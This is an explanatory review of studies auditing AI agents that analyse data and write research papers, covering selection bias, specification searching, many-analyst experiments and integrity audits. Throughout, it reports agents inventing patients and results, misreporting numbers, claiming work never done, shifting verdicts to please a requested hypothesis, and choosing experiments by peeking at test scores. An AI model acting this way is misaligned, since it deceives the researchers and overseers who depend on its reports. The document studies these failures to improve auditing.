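To look for errors in choosing patients, Li and colleagues made each agent submit its list of patients before answering any questions. For agents in the best framework, GPT-5 then checked up to 100 patients from each list against the protocol. The failures had several causes:

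- Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smallest model, submitted 88 invalid lists, and 27 of them included patients who did not exist. An audit would record this as fabrication.
- Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes submitted everyone it had considered, including the patients it had correctly excluded. This broke the rules for the file but needn't have affected the analysis.
- Some protocols were ambiguous. A study of atrial fibrillation excluded patients with "malignant cancer", and models disagreed about whether that covered someone with a past breast cancer.

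In the atrial fibrillation case, the two readings produce studies of slightly different people. An auditor should record which reading the agent used, but would need a further argument to call either one selection bias.

The screening was too coarse to measure selection bias. Li and colleagues rejected a list only if GPT-5 excluded more than 80% of the sampled patients, so a list could pass even if three quarters of its patients were ineligible. Removing the rejected lists lowered most agents' success rates by only 2–3%. GPT-5 also made mistakes. In trials on ten cohorts, it accepted an average of 93% of eligible patients and rejected 91% of ineligible ones, but in an asthma cohort it accepted only 52% of eligible patients.

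The check also couldn't find eligible patients whom the agent had missed, and such omissions are a more likely source of selection bias. If an agent drops everyone who died before a certain blood test, every remaining patient may still satisfy the protocol, so the list will look correct.

### A sound plan and a script that ignored it

An agent can also correctly describe a statistical problem and its solution, then write code that does something else. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's plans with its scripts, using data on 7,802 eyes treated with a course of injections for neovascular macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The reference was an earlier analysis, *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (Fu, Keenan and colleagues, 2021).

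The test used 27 separate runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nine, the model only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the outcomes to study, wrote an analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out a plan that the investigators had written from the published methods. One of these last nine runs failed completely.

All nine of Claude's own plans proposed a landmark analysis for one outcome, how long eyes kept good vision, to guard against immortal time and selection bias. In a landmark analysis, the researcher picks a moment after the start of follow-up, keeps only the patients still under observation then, groups them by what has happened so far and counts only later outcomes. In the earlier lung surgery example, a landmark at six months would compare 800 survivors who had surgery with 800 who didn't. A quarter of each group would die in the next six months,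 so the analysis would correctly show that the operation doesn't help.

The scripts were less reliable than the plans. In their plan, the investigators told Claude to leave the number of injections out of the Cox regression, the model that produces the hazard ratios. All eight completed scripts included this variable. In one of the other runs, Claude's own plan excluded the variable, but its script included it.

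The main hazard ratio measures how much faster an eye reached good vision if it could read five more letters on an eye chart at the start. The reference value was 1.434. Four of the eight scripts came within 0.01 of it, and the other four gave values between 1.219 and 1.264. The gap grows with larger differences in starting vision. For an eye that starts 20 letters ahead, a ratio of 1.434 implies reaching good vision at about 4.2 times the rate (1.434⁴), while 1.219 implies about 2.2 times.

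Wu and colleagues attribute the lower values to the injection count. That can't be the whole explanation, because four scripts included the count and still came close to the reference. How each script coded the variable must have mattered as well.

The investigators' plan gave a reason for the exclusion, but the main text of the article doesn't repeat it. Timing would be a good reason, because nobody knows on the first day how many injections an eye will receive. The total depends on how long treatment continues and how well the eye responds, so a script that treats it as a baseline characteristic uses information from the future. Updating the count at each visit fixes that problem but may leave another. If starting vision influences how many injections doctors give, the count is a mediator, and if disease severity affects both the injections and later vision, the count is also a collider.

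The original study's abstract, however, lists the number of injections as a predictor of reaching good vision, with a hazard ratio of 1.123, next to the ratio of 1.43 for starting vision. A note to the results table in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* also describes the injection count as a required variable that the agents failed to treat as changing over time. Fu and colleagues may have used the count in a separate model, or in a form that the scripts didn't reproduce. Claude clearly departed from the plan, but it is less clear that including injections was a causal error in itself. On the audit form, the departure is a coding fault, and whether the adjustment was also wrong would depend on what effect the paper claimed to estimate.

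An auditor who read only the plans would have missed all of this. Two of the best plans led to some of the worst scripts, while the least specific plan led to one of the most accurate scripts. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the regression formula in the code line by line.

Repeating a run doesn't always expose an error. When Claude worked from its own plans, seven of the nine runs included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. In six of the seven, Wu and colleagues traced the missing 184 eyes to a strict inequality ("more than") where the reference allowed equality ("at least"). Agreement between the runs made the wrong sample look dependable. The error was probably harmless, because the hazard ratios recorded for six of the seven runs all closely match the reference on the five-letter scale.

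The written summaries were usually cautious. Several stated that the results didn't establish causation, and some warned that doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment could confound the comparison. But two of the 17 summaries contained clinically important errors. One declared a drug superior for an outcome on which the reference had found no difference. The other reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, because the script had got the direction wrong. The summary called this result paradoxical but still offered an explanation for it. All 17 summaries used the same model and dataset, so these two cases are little guide to how often such errors would change conclusions in other research.

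### When the published answer is wrong

Treating a published analysis as the truth rewards agents for repeating its mistakes. If 30 of 100 published studies reached the wrong conclusion because of a causal error, an agent that analysed all 100 correctly would score 70%, while one that copied every error would score 100%. This scenario is realistic, given that Yaacoub and colleagues found possible bias in 70% of the drug studies they reviewed.

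The atrial fibrillation study in RWE-bench shows how this could happen. Its protocol excluded patients without enough data on blood glucose, triglycerides, weight or height. In intensive care, whether anyone takes these measurements may depend on how ill the patient is. If so, the exclusion could create selection bias, and an agent would have to reproduce that bias to match the paper.

Li and colleagues also illustrate their method with the abstract of a sepsis study, which found better survival among patients who received a protein called albumin in their first 24 hours of care than among those who received only standard fluids. Patients who died within a few hours had little chance to receive albumin, so immortal time could account for some of the benefit unless the researchers handled this early period properly.

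The eye study's own investigators later found faults in it. When Wu and colleagues tested the reference model, several important variables violated its assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time. The original code also did not account for the grouping of records by patient. Claude's scripts had the same weaknesses, so comparing their results with the published ones would not have exposed these faults. When the investigators explicitly asked for diagnostic checks, Claude completed them successfully in 17 of 18 runs.

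Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by having experts reassess each published design before it is used, and by accepting more than one defensible answer. The 174-question benchmark provides only one for each question, as its designers acknowledge. A few datasets, such as LaLonde's job-training data, offer a better standard because a randomised experiment supplies the answer.

Models may also have read the published answer during training. Li and colleagues warn that this could inflate scores on RWE-bench, since MIMIC is so widely used. In CauSciBench, GPT-5-mini's average score for choosing a method was 82% on textbook questions and 54% on real studies. The textbook questions' clean data and simple designs are a more likely explanation for most of this gap than memorization, because the model also averaged 82% on simulated questions, whose answers it couldn't have read.

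Wu and colleagues tested whether Claude remembered the published results by questioning it without any files. It could state the published sample size of 5,978 and the hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly with help from a web search, but it didn't know the dataset's variable names. In the actual runs, it reported 5,794 eyes or a ratio of 1.329 when its scripts produced those figures, and didn't change them to match the paper. Remembering the answer evidently didn't stop it from making mistakes in the code, although knowing the published methods could still have improved its plans. Wu and colleagues recommend repeating such tests on unpublished datasets.

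## Many AI analysts given the same data

In the eye study, most of the runs in which Claude followed its own plan produced the same sample, which was 184 eyes too small. By contrast, studies in which many people analyse the same data usually find that competent analysts disagree. Several groups repeated these studies with AI agents in 2026, and their results help show what we can learn about error from whether analysts agree.

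### Disagreement among human teams

In the best-known example, from 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), the odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card, to 2.93, meaning they had almost three times the odds.

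In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The factors the organisers could identify left about 95% of the variation unexplained.

Neither study measured how many teams made an error. Nine teams without a significant result don't contradict 20 teams with one, because the nine may have estimated the same effect less precisely. Teams may also have answered different questions. Engzell (2023) made this objection to the immigration study in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. The study's data included at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on subjects from pensions to housing, and immigration could plausibly affect some of these and not others. Breznau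 and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They said they had not set out to find the best test or to learn whether any team had established causality.

Disagreement is more informative when all analysts estimate exactly the same effect. If 40 find it positive and 20 find it negative, at least 20 have the direction wrong. That number rises to 40 if the true effect is negative, and to all 60 if it is zero. The split doesn't show whether the errors came from confounding, a collider or a faulty script.

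### Replacing the teams with agents

Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the football data and two other datasets. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) returned to the immigration question. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used ten years of trading records for a large US stock fund.

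| Experiment | Questions | Models and runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Red cards; whether AI help slows programmers down; television news and political views | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models; 4,946 runs | Runs often reached opposite conclusions |
| Miao and colleagues | Immigration and welfare; coffee and health; social media and teenage mental health; gut bacteria and body mass | Claude Sonnet 4.6; 160 runs | Agents with opposing beliefs reported diverging, often opposing results, and 86% of reports passed an AI review |
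| Alizadeh and colleagues | Immigration and social policy | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5; 20 runs of each per prompt | A request for supportive results raised Claude Code's supportive verdicts from 10% to 90% |
| Gao and Xiao | Six hypotheses about changes in the market | 100 agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6 | AI peer review left the spread of estimates unchanged, but seeing top-rated papers cut it by 80–99% within some groups of measures |

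Bertran and colleagues told every agent which effect to estimate, which answers much of Engzell's objection. An AI auditor read the full transcripts and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Among the 3,303 runs that passed, estimates for the television question still ranged from negative to positive.

The programming data came from a randomised trial, so confounding is an unlikely source of the disagreement. Yet the agents' conclusions depended most on their instructions when they analysed these data. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 66 percentage points higher among agents told to find support by any means than among agents told that the hypothesis was probably false. The gap was 34 points for the television question. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference.

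Balaji and colleagues traced the choices behind 204 of the football runs, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method of calculating standard errors accounted for about a quarter of the variation in verdicts that their model could explain. The choice of adjustment set accounted for about 4%, which could easily be chance. Standard errors affect whether a result counts as significant but have nothing to do with confounding, so most of the explained disagreement doesn't look like a dispute over what to adjust for. However, this comparison can't reveal a confounder that every run omitted, because it only measures the effect of choices that varied between runs.

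Runs of the same analysis can differ in very small choices. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), six models repeatedly carried out one analysis task, and separate runs could reach different conclusions. Some scripts broke ties differently when sorting records by date, so they counted different records as first occurrences. In a study of patients' first prescriptions, this kind of difference could change who enters the sample.

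### Opposing beliefs and requests for support

Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short statement of belief, such as being for or against immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. In each of ten rounds, the agent fitted ten specifications, each a complete set of choices about variables, sample and model. It then picked one of the 100 as its main finding.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew as they used earlier findings to decide what to try next, and again when they picked the final specification. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap an earlier analysis found between human teams with opposing views.

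One pair of agents found almost the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected confounding by differences between countries, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. The comparison over time may well be the better analysis, but an agent that looks for confounding only when it dislikes the result will reach biased conclusions overall, even if each adjustment is sound.

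Three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics read a summary of each of 40 chosen specifications, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31 (78%). They agreed only weakly with one another, and they didn't see the 99 specifications that each agent had left out. Miao and colleagues also reran the immigration test with every agent estimating the same effect, and a similar gap between the two groups remained. Both groups can't have been right on average, so a pass from these reviewers is weak evidence that an estimate is correct.

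Alizadeh and colleagues got a different result. Giving agents an anti-immigration belief changed some of their methods but had no detectable effect on their average estimates or their verdicts. The design may explain the difference, since these agents did not have to run 100 specifications and pick one. The models were also different.

An explicit request had a much larger effect on one agent. Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. But Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Codex did so in five runs, up from three.

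Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out a rule for reaching a verdict. Some of its normal plans required, for example, that at least four of six coefficients be negative and significant. Under the request, 12 of the 20 plans had no rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs ended with a verdict of support. An auditor who checked only the coefficients would have missed the problem. It belongs under the reach of the conclusion on the audit form, because changing the adjustment set would not fix it.

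### Reporting one result out of many

Selective reporting is a selection error in which the units are analyses instead of patients. It happens in four steps:

1. An agent runs many specifications on the same data. Each estimate reflects the true effect, chance and the peculiarities of that specification.
2. The agent looks at the results.
3. It keeps one specification because the result is significant or fits the hypothesis.
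4. The paper presents that specification as if the agent had planned it from the start.

In a causal diagram, the true effect and chance both point to the estimate, and the estimate points to whether the paper reports it. Reading only reported results therefore conditions on a consequence of a collider, the estimate. In the earlier publishing example, a published paper that lacked rigour had to be novel. Similarly, if the true effect is zero and an agent reports only significant results, every result readers see must come from chance or bias.

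The risk grows quickly with the number of tests. Suppose there is no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent tests is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

In 100 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99%. An agent looking for a positive effect can use only the false positives in that direction, which normally occur in 2.5% of tests. Its chance of finding at least one in 20 independent tests is still about 40%.

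Specifications run on one dataset are rarely independent, because they share most of their rows and variables. Suppose the 20 specifications form five groups of four that always give the same answer within each group. The agent has effectively run five tests, and its chance of at least one false positive falls to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If all 20 always agree, the chance is 5%. The average number of false positives is one in every case, but correlation makes them occur together, so more searches find none and a few find many.

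Agents make this kind of search fast and cheap. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, a run of 100 specifications took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The team also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years to break any real link with attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported effects that differed by 0.008, compared with 0.020 in the real data.

A paper may not fully describe even the one specification it reports. Balaji and colleagues found that 7–9% of the decisions in the football scripts were missing from the accompanying text. Systems that write whole papers can similarly select among entire experiments.

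### Running every defensible specification

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of defensible choices and report all the results. Miao and colleagues propose using the specifications that agents generate to measure how unusual a reported result is:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues compared 897 specifications from human teams with 4,392 from agents that had passed an AI review. If the human results were random draws from the same distribution as the agents' results, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, which they see as a sign of selective reporting. Another possible explanation is that people used methods the agents seldom tried. About a fifth of the human specifications relied on a type of model that the agents never used.

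If half the specifications in a multiverse analysis adjust for a collider, the share that supports a claim mixes sound results with biased ones. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) try to prevent this by dividing the work among four agents. The first lists the possible choices, the second rejects invalid ones before anyone has seen a result, the third runs the remaining combinations, and the fourth checks the code. They applied this method to ten anonymised studies from a management journal, producing 1,755 estimates at a cost of $28 to $96 per study.

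The validity check found errors that matter for a causal audit. "Paper A" adjusted for variables measured after the policy it studied, two of which jumped when the policy began. An auditor would record this as adjustment for variables the treatment could have changed. Without these controls, all 216 specifications still showed a positive effect, but the typical estimate was half the published one. "Paper D" relied on a subsample defined by a choice made after the policy, which an auditor would record as selection, and this restriction removed nearly all the treated observations from the later period.

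These judgements depend partly on the model making them. When a second company's model repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. In the fourth, the second model never considered a control for diverging trends, so it found the result much more robust.

The same researchers later applied a similar method to 324 finance papers, estimating 62,409 specifications in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). For claims with a stated direction, on average 68% of specifications kept the published direction, and 25% both kept it and had a p-value below 0.10.

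That doesn't mean 75% of the claims were wrong, because a real effect can lose significance if a specification uses a noisier measure or a smaller sample, and some specifications estimate a slightly different effect. The agents also had to rebuild the data for most papers, and they reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Support averaged 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the rest, so differences in the data may explain some of the failures.

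### When analysts agree and are wrong

The trading experiment shows how agents can come to agree without getting closer to the truth. One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found it grew about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found it fell about 5% a year. Both answers can be right because the share price roughly doubled over the period.

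Gao and Xiao then gave each agent written reviews from two AI reviewers. Many agents changed their methods, but the overall spread of estimates stayed about the same. After every agent read the five top-rated papers, the range covering the middle half of the estimates shrank by 98% for the gap between buying and selling prices and by 80% for the effect of trades on prices. But it more than doubled for market efficiency, because the top papers introduced a measure that agents calculated in different ways.

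Of the 90 agents that had measured volume in dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars. The agents were evidently copying, and Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates were no more correct than the first ones. Consensus can also come from a model's tendency to choose the same method. When Gao and Xiao gave the original task to 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares. Someone who saw only those runs might think volume had clearly fallen.

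Agreement is even less reassuring when everyone lacks the same variable. Take the earlier example in which doctors gave a treatment mostly to the sickest patients, and suppose the data file leaves out severity. Of 100 agents, 98 use this file. They may use different models and standard errors, but they all conclude that the treatment lowers recovery by about 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −24 to −16. The other two agents find severity in a second file, adjust for it and correctly report that the treatment raises recovery by 10 points.

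The two correct results have an m-value of 0.04 (2 × 2/100), so they look like the suspicious ones. Reviewers could prevent this by rejecting the other 98 analyses for omitting severity, but only if they knew severity mattered. The 20-test calculation doesn't help either, because it assumes each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. With a strong confounder and enough data, every test can be significant even when the treatment does nothing.

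A majority vote works only if the analysts' mistakes are independent. Suppose each of 11 analysts has a 30% chance of answering a yes/no question incorrectly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 8% of the time. If they all rely on the same assumption, and it has a 30% chance of being false, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time. Copies of one model are especially likely to share an assumption.

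A check that doesn't depend on agreement between analyses can expose an error they share. Gao and Xiao found that 91 of the 192 specifications for "Paper J" supported its published conclusion, so the conclusion looked fairly robust. But 90 of those 91 failed a placebo test, which checks for an effect before the treatment, when there can't be one. The design that did well on the test compared each unit with itself over time, and its estimate of the effect on the corrected sample was close to zero.

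## Audits of complete papers written by AI systems

An agent that writes a whole paper makes more choices than one that analyses a dataset someone else prepared. It may choose the question, the benchmarks and the comparison, and decide which of its experiments to report. Several groups have examined many such papers and published high failure rates. Most of the failures they counted were fabrication or misreporting, which an audit should record separately from causal errors.

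Four of these audits concern computational research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) set traps for two systems that write machine-learning papers. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models research tasks they could not complete honestly. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to scientists' papers. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers to review papers from a system that their company, Analemma, had built.

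| Audit | Material | What it counted | Rate for confounding, collider or selection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Two systems, four traps | Easy benchmarks, use of test data, choice of metric, choice of run | A trap failure rate for choosing runs by their test scores |
| Yang and colleagues | 231 runs, 11 kinds of trap | Misconduct and unsound work | A trap failure rate for confounding, from 21 runs |
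| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers | Honesty, completeness and scientific success | None, though one category is close to a selection error |
| Tang and colleagues | 140 papers, 282 reviews | Eight kinds of integrity failure | None, because confounding and selection share a category with other faults |

None of the four gives a rate for collider adjustment.

### Choosing which run to report

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write the paper. They invented a task so that the systems couldn't rely on remembered results. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether its label is "accept" or "reject". One condition might be that the row contains exactly three triangles. Each system has to develop a method that predicts the labels.

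For the first trap, Luo and colleagues made 20 benchmark datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless codes, shuffled the list for every run and told the system to pick four. In some runs they also showed it the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see those scores, and 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice.

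An auditor should treat these two habits differently. A method that does well on easy datasets may do badly on harder ones, so The AI Scientist v2's choices could produce type 2 selection bias, where the result is right for the datasets tested but wrong for the task as a whole. Agent Laboratory's choices were careless, but the shuffling made them unrelated to difficulty, so they wouldn't inflate its results on average. In ordinary use, the same habit could inflate results if someone listed the benchmarks from easiest to hardest.

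The second trap was designed to catch systems that peek at the test data. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which limits a method that doesn't peek to a score of about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked in any of its 20 runs, but The AI Scientist v2 beat the limit in five, three of them with a score of 100%, after using only part of the data or generating its own. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two runs. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention the change. Such changes belong under "Sample" on the audit form, but they are selection bias only if the system's reasons for keeping some rows were related to the result.

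The third trap involved two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. Luo and colleagues corrupted the test labels to make one measure lower than the other, then checked whether the systems reported only the higher one. They found no sign of this. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower.

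The fourth trap did expose a selection error. Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of a method, and a test set for measuring the chosen version once. Both systems run several candidate experiments and then score them to pick one to develop or report, and the scoring step has access to the test results.

Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects from each system, with five candidates per project. They arranged the candidates so that they ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores and asked the system to choose again, repeating each choice ten times.

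| Candidate chosen | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

After the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores about half the time, because that candidate now had the best test score. The reversal would have made no difference if the systems had ignored the test scores.

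This is again selective reporting, but of whole experiments instead of specifications, so the results that readers see are luckier than average. Suppose five candidates all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the agent tests each on 1,000 items. If their scores vary independently, the highest will average about 71.7%. A baseline that the agent ran only once will average 70%, so the paper will show a false improvement of about 1.7 points on average. With 10,000 test items, the false improvement shrinks to about half a point. It also shrinks if the candidates tend to get the same items wrong.

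The reversed scores don't show how often this error changes a real paper's conclusion. Validation and test scores usually agree, and when they do, choosing by either one picks the same candidate. The result also covers only two systems, both running on models that have since been surpassed. But a better model wouldn't necessarily remove the problem, since it arises from giving the scoring step access to the test results. A reader of the finished paper has little chance of noticing it, and an AI auditor that Luo and colleagues gave only the papers did about as well as guessing on the four faults.

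### One causal trap out of eleven

Yang and colleagues wrote three tasks for each of 11 traps. In one task, the agent has to report on vibrations in industrial machinery, but the data file contains only column headings. The right response is to explain that the analysis can't be done. The instructions made this harder by forbidding the agent to stop because of errors, missing data or uncertainty.

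The researchers marked each run themselves, using checklists they had written in advance. A run "failed" if it involved misconduct and was "flawed" if the work was merely unsound. Of the 231 runs, 15.6% failed, and 34.2% in total were failed or flawed. The most common failures were inventing data and breaking an explicit rule, such as faking the response from a service the agent couldn't reach.

Only the trap called "causal confusion" directly tests for one of the three causal errors. Its tasks concern advertising and shop sales, air pollution and visits to respiratory clinics, and irrigation and crop yields. Each dataset has an obvious source of confounding. For example, cold weather coincides with the flu season and also makes people burn more fuel for heating, which pollutes the air. The seven models attempted each task once. Of the 21 runs, four (19%) failed and another seven were flawed.

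In the advertising task, the company sets each shop's monthly advertising budget as a fixed share of its sales in the previous month. Past sales therefore influence advertising, and they also predict current sales because a busy shop tends to stay busy:

advertising ← last month's sales → this month's sales

Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated that each extra dollar of advertising brought in about $12 of sales, and claimed a return of roughly 1,099%. Advertising that had no effect could produce a similar figure if its budget were based on past sales. Suppose the budget is 8% of last month's sales. A shop that sold $100 more last month will spend $8 more on advertising this month, and if its sales hold steady, it will again sell $100 more. Dividing $100 by $8 gives $12.50 of sales per advertising dollar.

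In a code comment, Gemini considered using the budget rule and past sales as an instrument, but then ran a regression that compared each shop with itself over time. Yang and colleagues call the comment the right instinct. As written, though, the idea probably wouldn't have worked, because past sales predict current sales through customer demand as well as through advertising. The regression has a similar weakness, because it removes permanent differences between shops but not the effect of a good month that raises both budget and sales the next month.

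The 19% is the closest these four audits come to a rate for confounding, but it is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 42% even if the 21 runs were independent, which they weren't, because they shared three tasks. The seven flawed runs may have had problems other than confounding. A run could also pass the checklists by acknowledging the confounding, which is close to the rule suggested earlier for admitted limitations. That rule matters because Yang and colleagues often found agents listing limitations in a separate section without changing the main findings or recommendations.

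The traps also overlap. One task in a category about overconfidence asks how inflation is associated with returns on property investments. A report that used this association to recommend an inflation target would fail, although its mistake is causal. An auditor would need to reread the reports to find all such cases.

Two other traps, choosing easy benchmarks and reporting only favourable metrics, relate to selection, and only one of the 42 runs with these traps had a problem. One of the tasks closely resembles Luo and colleagues' test with 20 coded datasets, so newer models may handle the choice it tests better. But Yang and colleagues used a simple agent that doesn't score competing experiments, the step where Luo and colleagues found the clearest selection error.

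### When the paper doesn't match the work

For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, on topics including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each scientist specified what a successful follow-up had to establish, and AI agents received these conditions along with the original paper, its code and its data. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them for up to five rounds to check and improve their work.

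None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. An AI judge failed 114 of them (84%) on integrity, and only one of the 21 that passed was also complete. The table groups the integrity failures and shows how an audit form would probably classify each group. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Failure | Papers | Likely entry on an audit form |
|---|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code or protocol | 90 | Coding fault or misreporting |
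| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | Misreporting |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 | Fabrication or misreporting |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 | Possible selection error |
| The comparison or conclusion is misleading | 21 | Possible confounding, or a conclusion that goes too far |
| The paper misreports the baseline's results | 15 | Misreporting |
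| The paper presents typed-in results as computed | 2 | Fabrication |

The faults in the three largest groups would be serious in any paper, but they don't show whether the study's design could support a causal claim. An agent that accurately reported a confounded experiment could pass the integrity check.

Held-out data is data set aside for the final test. An agent that uses it to improve a method, or to decide which version to keep, can inflate scores in the same way as the selection step in The AI Scientist v2. The 23 papers make up 17% of the total, but the category doesn't show how the agents used the data or whether it changed any results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines the same judgments one criterion at a time and reports that papers almost never failed the criteria for test-set leakage. The 17% may therefore depend heavily on how Lee and colleagues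 grouped the criteria.

Missing experiments don't always cause selection bias. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built a completeness check from the same schedule, so the check showed that all 41 runs had finished even though four planned runs were missing. The agent had left those runs out before it could know their results, so the omission didn't favor lucky runs.

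The 84% also depends on a strict pass mark, since a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. If a paper could pass by meeting 90% of the integrity criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass on nine of its 15 papers instead of four, and GPT-6 Astra on 13 instead of 11. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which is some evidence against favouritism, but it passed twice as many of the papers as GPT-6 Astra had.

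Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. If agents tend to take the number from a better run, the effect is the same as selecting runs by their results, whereas random mix-ups will sometimes favour the new method and sometimes the baseline. An auditor could distinguish biased from random errors by recording whether each wrong number makes the paper's claim look stronger or weaker than the right one would.

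### Confounded comparisons in machine-learning papers

FARS (Fully Automated Research System) produced 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Analemma gave it nine starting topics and let it choose others. The company kept the weak papers and negative results in the collection.

Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They could see the code, logs and raw results, and had instructions to check for eight kinds of integrity failure. Tang and colleagues then used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the problems the volunteers described.

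| Problem | Reviews mentioning it | Reviews that also recorded a formal violation |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in experimental design | 64 (22.7%) | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 (13.1%) | 19 |
| Poor language or reasoning | 31 (11.0%) | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 (7.8%) | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 (7.4%) | 16 |
| False citations | 16 (5.7%) | 13 |
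| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 (2.5%) | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 (1.8%) | 1 |

The top row covers both confounding and selection. It includes unequal comparisons, in which the new method gets more data or computing time than the baseline. Suppose an agent trains its new method for 20,000 steps and the baseline for 10,000, and the extra steps alone raise the score by three points. The paper will report a three-point gain even if the new method is no better. The agent's set-up determines both which method is used and how long it trains, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Rerunning the baseline for 20,000 steps would separate them.

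This row also covers selection errors, such as reporting only the luckiest random seeds or leaving out runs that went badly, as well as data leakage and hypotheses invented after the results were in. Tang and colleagues give only the combined count, so 22.7% is an upper limit on the share of reviews that mentioned confounding under this heading.

This figure is also a share of reviews, not papers. Each paper had up to three reviews, so the 64 reviews could cover anywhere from 22 to 64 of the 140 papers (16% to 46%). Reviewers may also have missed some faults, especially in the 45 papers with only one reviewer. On the other hand, only a third of the reviews that mentioned a design fault recorded it as a formal violation. Tang and colleagues asked reviewers to reserve that label for deception or for claims that the files contradicted, so an honest but confounded comparison would not qualify.

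In a separate count of ordinary weaknesses, 17.7% of the reviews included the criticism that a paper read too much into its results. On an audit form, an auditor would record these cases under the reach of the conclusion, and some of them may be causal claims that the experiment couldn't support.

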